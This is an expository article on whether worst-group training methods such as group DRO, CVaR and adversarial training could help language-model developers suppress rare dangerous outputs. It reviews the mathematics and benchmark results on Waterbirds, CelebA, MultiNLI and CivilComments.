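# Whether worst-group training results transfer to suppressing rare dangerous behaviors in language models

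## What worst-group training is and what transfer would mean

Worst-group training is a family of machine-learning methods that aim to raise a model's accuracy on the kind of example it handles worst. Researchers developed the methods mostly for classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of categories, and tested them on datasets where every example belongs to a known group. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, have a problem that looks similar. Their models behave acceptably nearly all of the time but rarely do something dangerous, such as giving a user instructions for making a toxic gas. Developers could treat these rare cases as another group the model handles badly, but whether that works depends on what the methods assume about groups. Most of those assumptions are visible in the mathematics.

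### Accurate on average, wrong on one group

The usual teaching example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. A classifier must label each picture as showing a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

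A classifier that used the background and ignored the bird would label about 95% of those training images correctly, but it would get all 56 waterbirds on land wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the predefined group of test examples it handles worst, would be zero despite its good average accuracy.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples:

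$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;\,x_i,y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), $n$ is the number of training examples, $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, and $y_i$ is its correct label. The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 of the 4,795 training examples, so it gets about 1.2% of the weight in this average. Suppose a shortcut adds 1 to the loss on each of those 56 images and subtracts 0.02 from the loss on each of the other 4,739. The total loss falls by about 39, so the shortcut lowers the average loss that ERM minimizes.

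### Taking the worst case over a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the single average with the worst average over a chosen set:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;\,x,y)\big]$$

$Q$ is a probability distribution over examples, and $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}$ is the expected value when examples come from $Q$. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution that the designer wants the model to handle. The supremum, written $\sup$, is the largest expected loss over all distributions in the set (strictly, the least upper bound). Training chooses the parameters that minimize this loss. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, the formula reduces to ERM.

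*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey that calls the uncertainty set the "ambiguity set", credits DRO to Herbert Scarf. In 1958 Scarf studied a newsvendor who must decide how much to stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. A plan built on a single assumed distribution can do badly if the assumption is wrong, and a plan that treats every conceivable outcome alike can be far too cautious. DRO is a compromise between the two, and the designer sets how cautious it is by choosing $\mathcal{Q}$.

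The set of distributions chosen for training determines what the method can guarantee. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) points out that a model's expected loss on any distribution inside the set can be no higher than the worst-case value. This bound does not extend to distributions outside the set. A larger set broadens the guarantee, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that very general sets can yield overly pessimistic models, because training then accounts for distributions that would not occur in practice.

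### Three choices of uncertainty set

Group DRO uses a fixed list of groups. Its uncertainty set is every mixture of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{w\in\Delta_m}\ \big[w_1L_1(\theta)+\dots+w_mL_m(\theta)\big]\;=\;\min_{\theta}\ \max\big\{L_1(\theta),\dots,L_m(\theta)\big\}$$

There are $m$ groups. $L_1(\theta)$ is the expected loss on examples from the first group, $w_1$ is that group's share of the mixture, and so on up to group $m$. The list of shares is $w$, and $\Delta_m$ is the set of all possible lists of $m$ nonnegative shares that add up to one. The two sides are equal because the loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it. If the four Waterbirds groups had losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, no mixture could have a loss above 0.9, and a mixture made entirely of the last group would have a loss of exactly 0.9.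 So minimizing the highest loss over all mixtures is the same as minimizing the loss of the worst group. The method requires a group label for every training example, but not for the examples the model is later used on.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure with a long history in finance, dispenses with the labels. It is the average loss within the worst fraction of cases, and for a set of training examples *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) writes it in a form equivalent to this:

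$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\theta)=\sup_{p\in\Delta_n}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,\ell(\theta;\,x_i,y_i)\ :\ p_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}\ \text{for every } i\Big\}$$

The fraction $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and $p_i$ is the weight on example $i$. The weights add up to one, as the shares did in group DRO, but no single weight may exceed $1/(\alpha n)$. One finds the worst weights by sorting the examples from highest loss to lowest and giving each the maximum weight until the total reaches one. With $\alpha$ = 56/4,795 on Waterbirds, the cap is 1/56, and all the weight falls on the 56 images with the highest loss, whatever they show. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the ordinary average. Training with CVaR means choosing $\theta$ to minimize the loss under these worst weights.

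CVaR can stand in for group DRO when the groups are unknown. Any group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is among the subpopulations in the supremum, so its loss cannot be higher than the CVaR. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper on training without group labels, gives the practical condition that $\alpha$ should be close to the smallest group's share of the data. For the simple case of estimating a mean from a mixture of populations, Duchi and Namkoong proved that as $\alpha$ shrinks toward zero, the CVaR solution, which uses no population labels, approaches the one that minimizes the worst population's loss. CVaR also applies to other kinds of cases, such as the many answers a language model might give to one prompt.

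Adversarial training takes its worst case around each input instead of across the dataset. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard formula for image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

$D$ is the distribution of ordinary examples, $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $S$ is the set of changes that an attacker may make. For images, $S$ might allow every pixel to shift by an amount too small for a person to notice. The inner maximization is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimization trains the model on what the attack found. In practice, a search program carries out the attack by starting somewhere inside $S$, taking small steps in whatever direction raises the loss, and moving back inside $S$ whenever a step leaves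 it. A low adversarial loss guarantees that no allowed attack succeeds, provided the search finds the maximum.

This too is a form of DRO. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as the special case where the uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how far probability must move to turn the first into the second. In the version that matches ordinary adversarial training, the distance is the longest single move, so the ball contains every distribution that can be made by moving each example no more than a fixed distance. *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves the equivalence, using a distance that lets inputs move but does not let labels change.

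This formulation is less precise for language models. Nobody can add a small number to a sentence, so $x+\delta$ has to mean any prompt that a person or program can reach by rewriting, and $S$ becomes a set that nobody can write down. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, describes how developers create attacks meant to draw out harmful behavior, then train the model to refuse them. The uncertainty set is then, in effect, the set of attacks that the developer's own attackers find.

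Group DRO and CVaR, when computed on a training set, can only reweight the examples in it. Adversarial training can put weight on inputs that appear in no dataset, which matters a good deal for rare failures. Duchi and Namkoong make this point about Wasserstein balls in general and add that covering such inputs makes the optimization much harder to compute.

### One failure in a million

The smallest group in Waterbirds makes up 1.2% of the training images. Dangerous outputs of a deployed language model can be rarer by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a model fails on one prompt in a million, and its developer draws 4,795 prompts at random from the traffic, as many as Waterbirds has training images. The chance that the sample contains no failure is $(1-10^{-6})^{4795}$, or about 99.5%.

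| | A group with 56 of 4,795 examples | A failure on one prompt in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number in a random sample of 4,795 | 56 | 0.005 |
| Chance that the sample contains none | Less than 1 in 10²⁴ | About 99.5% |
| Random examples needed to expect 56 cases | 4,795 | 56 million |

When a group is empty, group DRO has no examples from which to estimate its loss. CVaR doesn't help either, because it only reweights the 4,795 losses, and none of them reflects the failure. A developer could collect more prompts, but would need about 3 million random ones for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

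A deployed model receives far more prompts than an evaluation set contains. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. Such a model produces one harmful output a day on average, or a thousand if it answers a billion queries a day. A model can therefore pass its tests and still produce harmful outputs daily in use, even if the test queries perfectly resemble the real ones.

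"One prompt in a million" can also describe quite different situations. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another time. Angell and colleagues therefore separate the distribution of inputs from the distribution of outputs. A model might fail every time on one prompt in a million, or once in a thousand tries on one prompt in a thousand. The overall rate is the same, but in the second case a developer who tries each prompt once could have several of the dangerous prompts and see no failures.

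### How dangerous outputs differ from benchmark groups

Dangerous outputs are rare, a sample-size problem that collecting more data can reduce. They differ from benchmark groups in three other ways: people deliberately try to elicit them, they are open-ended, and they do not form a stable group.

Unlike a waterbird classifier, a language model has users who deliberately search for its failures. When people who want a harmful answer find a prompt that produces one, they can reuse it and share it. A failure that occurs once in a million random samples can therefore be common among these users, who matter most. Developers already use adversarial training on nearly all of the most capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and attackers still succeed at a high rate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda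 with more than 100 contributors, likewise says that users can consistently circumvent the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical capabilities.

The designers of Waterbirds could list all four of its groups because they chose the bird types and backgrounds, but no comparable list exists for the harms a general-purpose model might cause. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a study in which crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior from an AI assistant, calls the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded". The researchers knew their dataset was incomplete because informal testing inside the company had found successful types of attack that it lacked. A language model's outputs are also open-ended. The loss on a photograph of a gull can be computed from its one correct label, but a page of generated text has no such label, so a person or another model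 has to judge whether it is harmful. Training can then only reduce the harms that the judge recognizes.

The last difference is that the set of prompts that defeat a language model changes with each round of training, whereas a picture of a waterbird on land stays in its group however the classifier changes. Attackers change their methods too. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of how to detect jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), reports that a fixed detector eventually becomes ineffective because the attacks drift away from those it learned. Adversarial training is better suited to these changes than group DRO because it can search for new prompts after every update, though it still depends on the searcher keeping up with the attackers.

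### What might transfer

"Worst-group training transfers to language models" could mean that the objective transfers, or the algorithm, or the practical lessons researchers learned while making the methods work. An experiment can support one of these and count against another, so each experiment on language models should be judged on all three separately.

The objective is to minimize the worst-case loss instead of the average. It transfers if a developer can specify both an uncertainty set that includes the dangerous behavior and a loss that increases when the behavior occurs, and if the resulting model misbehaves less than one trained on the same data to minimize the average loss. Developers can pursue this objective with different training procedures. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the group DRO solution also minimizes the average loss under some fixed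 weighting of the examples. They also constructed a small non-convex example where no fixed weighting works, and the losses of neural networks are not convex.

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm for group DRO keeps a running weight for each group. At every step it draws an example from one group, raises that group's weight by an amount that grows with the loss, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then updates the model, taking a larger step when the group's weight is higher. Groups with persistently high losses thus gain influence during training. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. Their bound also grows with the number of groups, which suggests that adding groups may be a poor way to cover an open-ended set of harms. To transfer, the algorithm would need groups that a developer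 can name in advance and sample from throughout training.

The practical lessons about data, regularization and model selection might carry over even if nobody ran group DRO on a language model. The training data has to include the rare cases, and someone has to be able to tell which they are. Regularization techniques, such as stopping training early or penalizing large parameters, keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. This matters because a model with zero loss on every training example is already optimal for both the average and the worst group, so training on the worst-case objective can't improve it further. Model selection means choosing among finished models by their scores on held-out validation data. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the validation set so that the small groups had enough images to measure, and they cautioned that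 a skewed set would make the choice noisier. With a one-in-a-million failure, a random validation set the size of the Waterbirds one would almost certainly contain no failures, and every candidate model would look equally safe.

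## Group DRO on birds, faces and sentence pairs, and what later tests found

Much of what researchers know about making worst-group training work comes from experiments that Sagawa and colleagues ran in 2019 on datasets of birds, faces and sentence pairs. Group DRO beat ERM by large margins, but mostly when the models did not fit their training data perfectly. When other researchers repeated the comparison with better-tuned ERM, more datasets and harder test sets, some of the gains shrank, and simpler methods reproduced others.

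### Groups built from a label and a misleading clue

In all three datasets, Sagawa and colleagues grouped examples by the combination of their correct label and an attribute that helps predict the label in the training data but should not decide the answer. Researchers call this link between attribute and label a spurious correlation. In Waterbirds, the attribute is the background.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The classifier predicts whether a person's hair is blond or dark, and the attribute is gender. Few of the men are blond, so a classifier can do well on average by using signs of maleness to predict dark hair. Blond men are the smallest of the four groups, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or about 0.9%.

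MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers often used negation when they wrote the contradictions, so the words "no", "never", "nobody" and "nothing" became correlated with the contradiction label. Dividing the pairs by label and by whether the second sentence contains a negation word gives six groups. The smallest group, in which the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, or about 0.7%.

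Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, for the photographs and BERT, an early language model, for the sentence pairs. Both models had already been trained on other, larger datasets.

### How the weights move

At each step, group DRO picks a group $g$ at random, each with the same probability, and draws a training example $(x,y)$ from it. It then updates the group's weight $w_g$, rescales all the weights, and updates the model. The two updates are

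$$w_g \leftarrow w_g\,e^{\eta_w \ell(\theta;\,x,y)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta_\theta\,w_g\,\nabla\ell(\theta;\,x,y)$$

The step size $\eta_w$ sets how fast the weights change, and $\eta_\theta$ sets how fast the model changes. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the model moves the opposite way.

Suppose four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each and $\eta_w$ is 0.1. One group has a loss of 2, and the others each have a loss of 0.1. After the algorithm has drawn each group once, the hard group's weight is about 0.29. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 0.69 after ten such rounds and 0.94 after twenty. In real training, the hard group's loss falls as training puts more weight on it, and its weight stops growing once its loss is no higher than the others'.

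An earlier version of group DRO selected the group with the worst average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found that it was sometimes unstable. Their version changes the group weights gradually, and its training time differs from ERM's by less than 5% for the same number of passes through the data. It also samples every group equally often, which balances the groups even before the weights change. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the changing weights from the effect of the balanced sampling.

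### What the 2019 experiments found

Sagawa and colleagues first trained with the usual settings until the models fitted the training data almost perfectly. They then tried two stronger forms of regularization: a much larger penalty on parameter size, and early stopping after one pass through the images or three through the sentence pairs. Finally, they searched over penalties and stopping points and compared the best version of each method. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

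| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | MultiNLI: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Large parameter penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | No benefit | No benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |
| Best version of each | 63.7 | 91.4 | 47.8 | 88.9 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

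With the usual settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. The models already classified at least 99% of every group's training examples correctly, so there was little left for a worst-group objective to improve. If $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest group's share of the training data, then

$$\max_g \hat L_g(\theta)\ \le\ \frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}\,\hat L(\theta)$$

Here $\hat L_g$ is the average training loss in group $g$, and $\hat L$ is the average over all the training data. The inequality holds because losses are never negative, so no group can contribute more than the total. As the average training loss approaches zero, the worst group's training loss does too. On Waterbirds, $1/\alpha_{\min}$ is 4,795/56, or about 86, so if the average training loss is 0.0001, the worst group's is at most 0.0086.

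The models still failed on new examples from the small groups. On CelebA, both methods correctly classified at least 99.9% of the blond men in the training set, but worst-group accuracy on the test set was only 41.1%. The objective controls the training loss, but the problem here was the generalization gap, the difference between training and test performance.

Waterbirds was a partial exception. Group DRO scored 76.9% there against 60.0% for ERM, although both models classified every training image correctly. A model can have perfect accuracy and still have nonzero loss, so the two objectives may still have been pushing the weights in different directions when training ended.

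Stronger regularization narrows the generalization gap, but it also stops the model from fitting every training example. ERM then fits the small groups poorly because they barely affect the average loss. With a large parameter penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 35.7% on the training data and 21.3% on the test data, while group DRO's was 97.5% and 84.6%.

The comparison of 86.0% with 6.7% exaggerates group DRO's advantage, because ERM had made only one pass through 4,795 images. ERM reached 60.0% when it trained for longer. The last row of the table gives a fairer comparison, with group DRO ahead by about 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower than ERM's.

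### Adjusting for group size

Even with strong regularization, the generalization gap differed between groups. In the Waterbirds model with a large parameter penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to testing in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \left\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

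Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, and $C$ is a constant the developer chooses by trying several values on validation data. The square root comes from statistical bounds on the gap between a model's training performance and its true performance. These bounds shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$.

On Waterbirds the best value of $C$ was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss of the largest group (3,498 images). Training therefore treats the small group as the worse of the two until its loss is about 0.23 lower than the largest group's. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. CelebA gained only 1.1 points, because its groups had more similar gaps. Setting $C$ to 4 on Waterbirds overcorrected and hurt the larger groups.

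The adjustment cannot help with an empty group, because the correction is then infinite and there is no training loss to add it to.

### Why discarding data can beat reweighting it

Besides using group DRO, a developer can give small groups more influence by reweighting examples by fixed amounts or by subsampling the large groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that these two methods behave very differently in large models, even though both balance the groups.

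Researchers trained image classifiers of increasing size on CelebA, reweighting the examples so that each group counted equally. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst test group. Networks large enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60% of theirs, although their average error was lower. When the researchers instead cut every group to the size of the smallest group, which left 3.4% of the training data, a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small reweighted network's 11.3%.

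Sagawa and colleagues explained the difference by counting how many examples a model has to memorize. A large model can reach zero training error on Waterbirds by judging by the background and memorizing the 240 or so images where the background misleads, or by judging by the bird and memorizing the images where the bird is hard to recognize. If one bird in ten were hard to recognize, the second solution would require memorizing about 480 images, twice as many as the first. They hypothesize that training favors the solution that requires less memorization, which in this example is relying on the background.

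Reweighting leaves these counts unchanged. Subsampling to 56 images per group leaves 224 images, and the background now doesn't match the bird in half of them. The model would have to memorize 112 images if it relied on the background but only about 22 if it relied on the bird.

The researchers tested this account on artificial data, varying the group sizes and the reliability of each clue. Larger models did worse on the small groups only when the large groups made up enough of the data and the misleading clue was informative enough. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group too. The researchers also proved, for a simplified linear model, that if the groups are very unequal and the misleading clue has little noise, a large enough model will with high probability get at least two thirds of its worst group wrong, which is worse than guessing at random between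 two labels.

### When reweighting makes no difference at all

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proved a broader result. Under certain conditions, every method that trains on a weighted average of the example losses ends with the same model as ERM, even if the weights change during training. These methods include group DRO, CVaR and ordinary reweighting.

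The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with more parameters than training examples, which predicts $\langle\theta,x\rangle$, the sum of each input feature times its parameter. With a squared-error loss, each training step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^{(t)}\,\big(\langle\theta^{(t)},x_i\rangle-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

The weight on example $i$ at step $t$ is $q_i^{(t)}$, and $\eta$ is the step size. Every step moves the parameters by a linear combination of the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, so the total movement is also such a combination. If no training input is a combination of the others, only one such movement makes the model fit all $n$ examples exactly, so the weights affect the path to that fit but not the final parameters.

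For example, suppose a model has three parameters that all start at zero. It is trained on two examples, the input (1, 0, 0) with target 1 and the input (0, 1, 1) with target −1. Training can only reach parameters of the form $(a, b, b)$. Fitting the first example requires $a=1$, and fitting the second requires $2b=-1$, so the result is (1, −0.5, −0.5) whether the second example has the same weight as the first or a thousand times as much.

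Zhai and colleagues extended this to neural networks, but only under strong conditions. The network must be fully connected (every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next) and extremely wide. It must be trained indefinitely with squared-error loss and a small step size, and each example's weight must settle at a positive value. For classification with the usual logistic loss, the result without regularization covers only linear models, which all approach the classifier with the widest margin between the two classes.

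The result still holds approximately under weak regularization. If a regularized network trained with squared error still reaches a training loss below a small number $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The weights can matter much only if regularization is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data, which agrees with the experiments on CelebA.

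The theorem does not apply to models whose training is stopped early, and early stopping made group DRO work on MultiNLI. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that the very wide networks they analyzed may not behave like ordinary ones. Subsampling also avoids the theorem, because the discarded examples have no weight and the model never has to fit them. The final model in the theorem still depends on which examples are in the training set and on the starting parameters, so Zhai and colleagues suggest collecting more data or starting from a better pretrained model. They also suggest changing the loss itself, for instance to require wider margins for small groups.

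### Simple balancing against special methods

If balance accounts for most of the benefit, simple balancing should do about as well as group DRO. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, using the three datasets from 2019 and a fourth, CivilComments. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate and batch size, ran each five times, and kept the combination with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

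They also included Just Train Twice, which needs no group labels during training. It trains a model briefly with ERM and collects the training examples the model gets wrong, assuming that many come from groups where the misleading clue fails. It then trains a second model on a dataset where those examples appear many times. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Group labels in training? | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
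|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Reweighting classes | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

ERM did far better here than in 2019, and group DRO's lead over it fell from 28 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 points to 7 on CelebA. Much of the original lead had come from comparing group DRO with poorly tuned ERM. Just Train Twice barely improved on the tuned ERM on average. Giving each class equal weight, which needs only the ordinary labels, did better than both.

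Subsampling scored 1.7 points lower than group DRO on average and trained about seven times faster per pass. It was also the least sensitive to regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues limited the comparison to weakly regularized models, subsampling lost 1.5 points, while group DRO lost 10.3 and reweighting the groups lost 12, as one would expect from the work on memorization.

The MultiNLI results are the best evidence that group DRO's changing weights help more than balancing the groups does. Group DRO beat ERM there by about 10 points, almost the same as in 2019, and beat both ways of balancing the groups by more than 8. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that full balancing is too drastic for this dataset. Negation words are a mild problem because they appear in only about 7% of the sentence pairs, yet subsampling discards more than 95% of the data to deal with them. Group DRO can instead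 raise the small groups' weights by only as much as their losses require.

Group labels mattered most when choosing among trained models. All the scores in the table depend on a validation set with group labels, even for methods that train without them. When Idrissi and colleagues instead chose models by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Group DRO lost 14.9 points, whereas its lead over the best method that trained without group labels was only 4.3 points.

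### A language case: toxic comments

CivilComments is the benchmark in this group closest to the problem of harmful text. A classifier must decide whether comments from online forums are toxic. Annotators also marked whether each comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBT, Black, white, Christian, Muslim or another religion. In the version that Idrissi and colleagues used to train group DRO, 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. A classifier can therefore treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity, flagging harmless comments about Muslims or gay people and missing toxic ones that name no identity.

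Worst-group accuracy was 61.3% with ERM. It rose to 72.0% with group reweighting, 71.8% with group subsampling and 69.9% with group DRO, and the differences among these three were within the noise. Subsampling by class alone lowered it to 51.2%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that discarding examples at random, without checking their groups, can remove much of a small group.

Despite these gains, the best method still misclassified more than a quarter of its worst group. The task was also much easier to set up than suppressing a dangerous output. The smallest of the four training groups had 12,731 labeled comments, and the classifier only had to judge existing text.

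### Twelve datasets and four kinds of shift

The largest of these comparisons is SubpopBench, from *Change is Hard* by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023). They trained more than 10,000 models to test 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They also separated four ways the groups at test time can differ from those in training, and measured whether balancing part of a network helped with each.

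For these measurements, the researchers divided each network into two parts. The earlier layers turn an input into features, such as the shape of a beak, and the final layer uses those features to choose a label. The table shows how much worst-group accuracy changed relative to ERM when they balanced the training of one part or the other.

| Kind of shift | What happens in the training data | Balancing the final layer | Balancing the earlier layers |
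|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute predicts the label, but not at test time | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are rare | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Unseen attributes | Some attributes never appear | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For the first two kinds, ERM seems to learn good enough features, but the final layer weights them badly. Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, is based on this idea. A developer trains a network with ERM, then retrains only the final layer on a small balanced dataset. This method had the highest average worst-group accuracy across the 12 datasets, at 66.2%, compared with 64.5% for group DRO and 59.9% for ERM. On Waterbirds it scored 89.0%, compared with 69.1% for ERM.

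None of the methods made much progress on attribute imbalance or unseen attributes. The attribute imbalance result needs care because Yang and colleagues ran their main comparison without attribute labels in either the training or validation data, so methods designed for groups had to use the classes instead. Missing labels can make a large difference. On MultiNLI, which they count as a case of attribute imbalance, no method in the main comparison beat ERM by more than half a point, but group DRO had gained 10 or 11 points with group labels in both earlier studies.

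Group labels don't help when a group has no training examples. On the three datasets where some test attributes never appear in training, scores average 46.2% for group DRO, 46.2% for last-layer retraining and 46.5% for ERM. A few methods gained several points on one of the datasets, but none did so consistently. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more varied image collections did consistently raise worst-group accuracy, as the theory of Zhai and colleagues would suggest.

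The main comparison on CivilComments was also less encouraging than the one with group labels. Group DRO scored 61.5%, slightly below ERM's 63.2%, and Just Train Twice scored 51.0%. The best result, 68.6%, came from milder class reweighting that uses the square root of the usual weights.

Yang and colleagues qualify the finding that model selection requires group labels. When they chose models by accuracy on the worst class, which requires only ordinary labels, they lost less than 2 points on average compared with using group labels. Choosing by overall accuracy was much worse, losing 15 points relative to the best possible choice on six representative datasets. Accuracy on the worst class can reveal a neglected group if the group makes up enough of its class. On CelebA, for example, blond men are about 6% of the blond training images, and selecting by the worst class lost 5 points.

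Among the trained models, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which worst-group accuracy doesn't measure. Precision is the share of examples assigned a label for which that label is correct. A classifier can catch more of the rare cases but lose precision by raising more false alarms.

### When the group itself changes

All these tests depend on someone having defined the groups correctly. In a supplementary experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender attribute with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups instead of four. Group DRO still scored 78.9% on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the right groups and 37.8% for ERM. It can therefore tolerate rough group definitions, at least when one attribute is a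 good proxy for the right one.

Group DRO tolerates changes inside a group less well than changes in the groups' proportions, because it assumes that the examples in each group will look the same at test time as they did in training. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) deliberately broke this assumption. They trained on a version of CelebA whose blond men wore no glasses, then tested on blond men who did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original dataset to 59.8%, and that of last-layer retraining fell from 80.7% to 50.3%.

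Their own method combines group DRO with a form of adversarial training. It lets each group's distribution shift by a limited distance, set in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ so that smaller groups can shift further. For each example, training first changes the features that feed the network's final layer to raise the loss, then updates the group weights and the model as group DRO does. This method scored 90.4% on the original CelebA and 72.1% on the version with glasses. It recovered some of the lost accuracy, but adding glasses, an ordinary change, still lowered accuracy by 18 points.

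Results on other datasets varied. In a digit-recognition task, Jo and colleagues rotated the images of the smallest group by 90 degrees at test time. Group DRO's score fell from 73.1% to 65.9%, while the score of their own method fell from 73.6% to 71.8%.

On Waterbirds, they trained with ducks and other waterfowl as the only waterbirds on land, then tested with seabirds. Worst-group accuracy seemed to rise for both methods, but this was because the original dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. With the labels corrected, group DRO scored 94.1% without the shift and 91.7% with it. Small differences between methods on the usual, uncorrected version of Waterbirds therefore deserve little weight.

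### Too few examples to choose a model

Most of the favorable results depend on validation data with a reasonable number of worst-group examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) removed that advantage. Its training and validation sets were small and shared the same strong spurious correlation, as might happen in medical imaging when every available scan comes from the same few hospitals. The study compared group DRO and last-layer retraining with newer methods that use explanations of a model's decisions to find and correct its mistakes.

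The small groups had too few validation examples for choosing settings or finished models reliably. Last-layer retraining has a further weakness here, because the smallest group limits the size of its balanced dataset. With four groups and five examples in the smallest, a developer would have only 20 examples for retraining.

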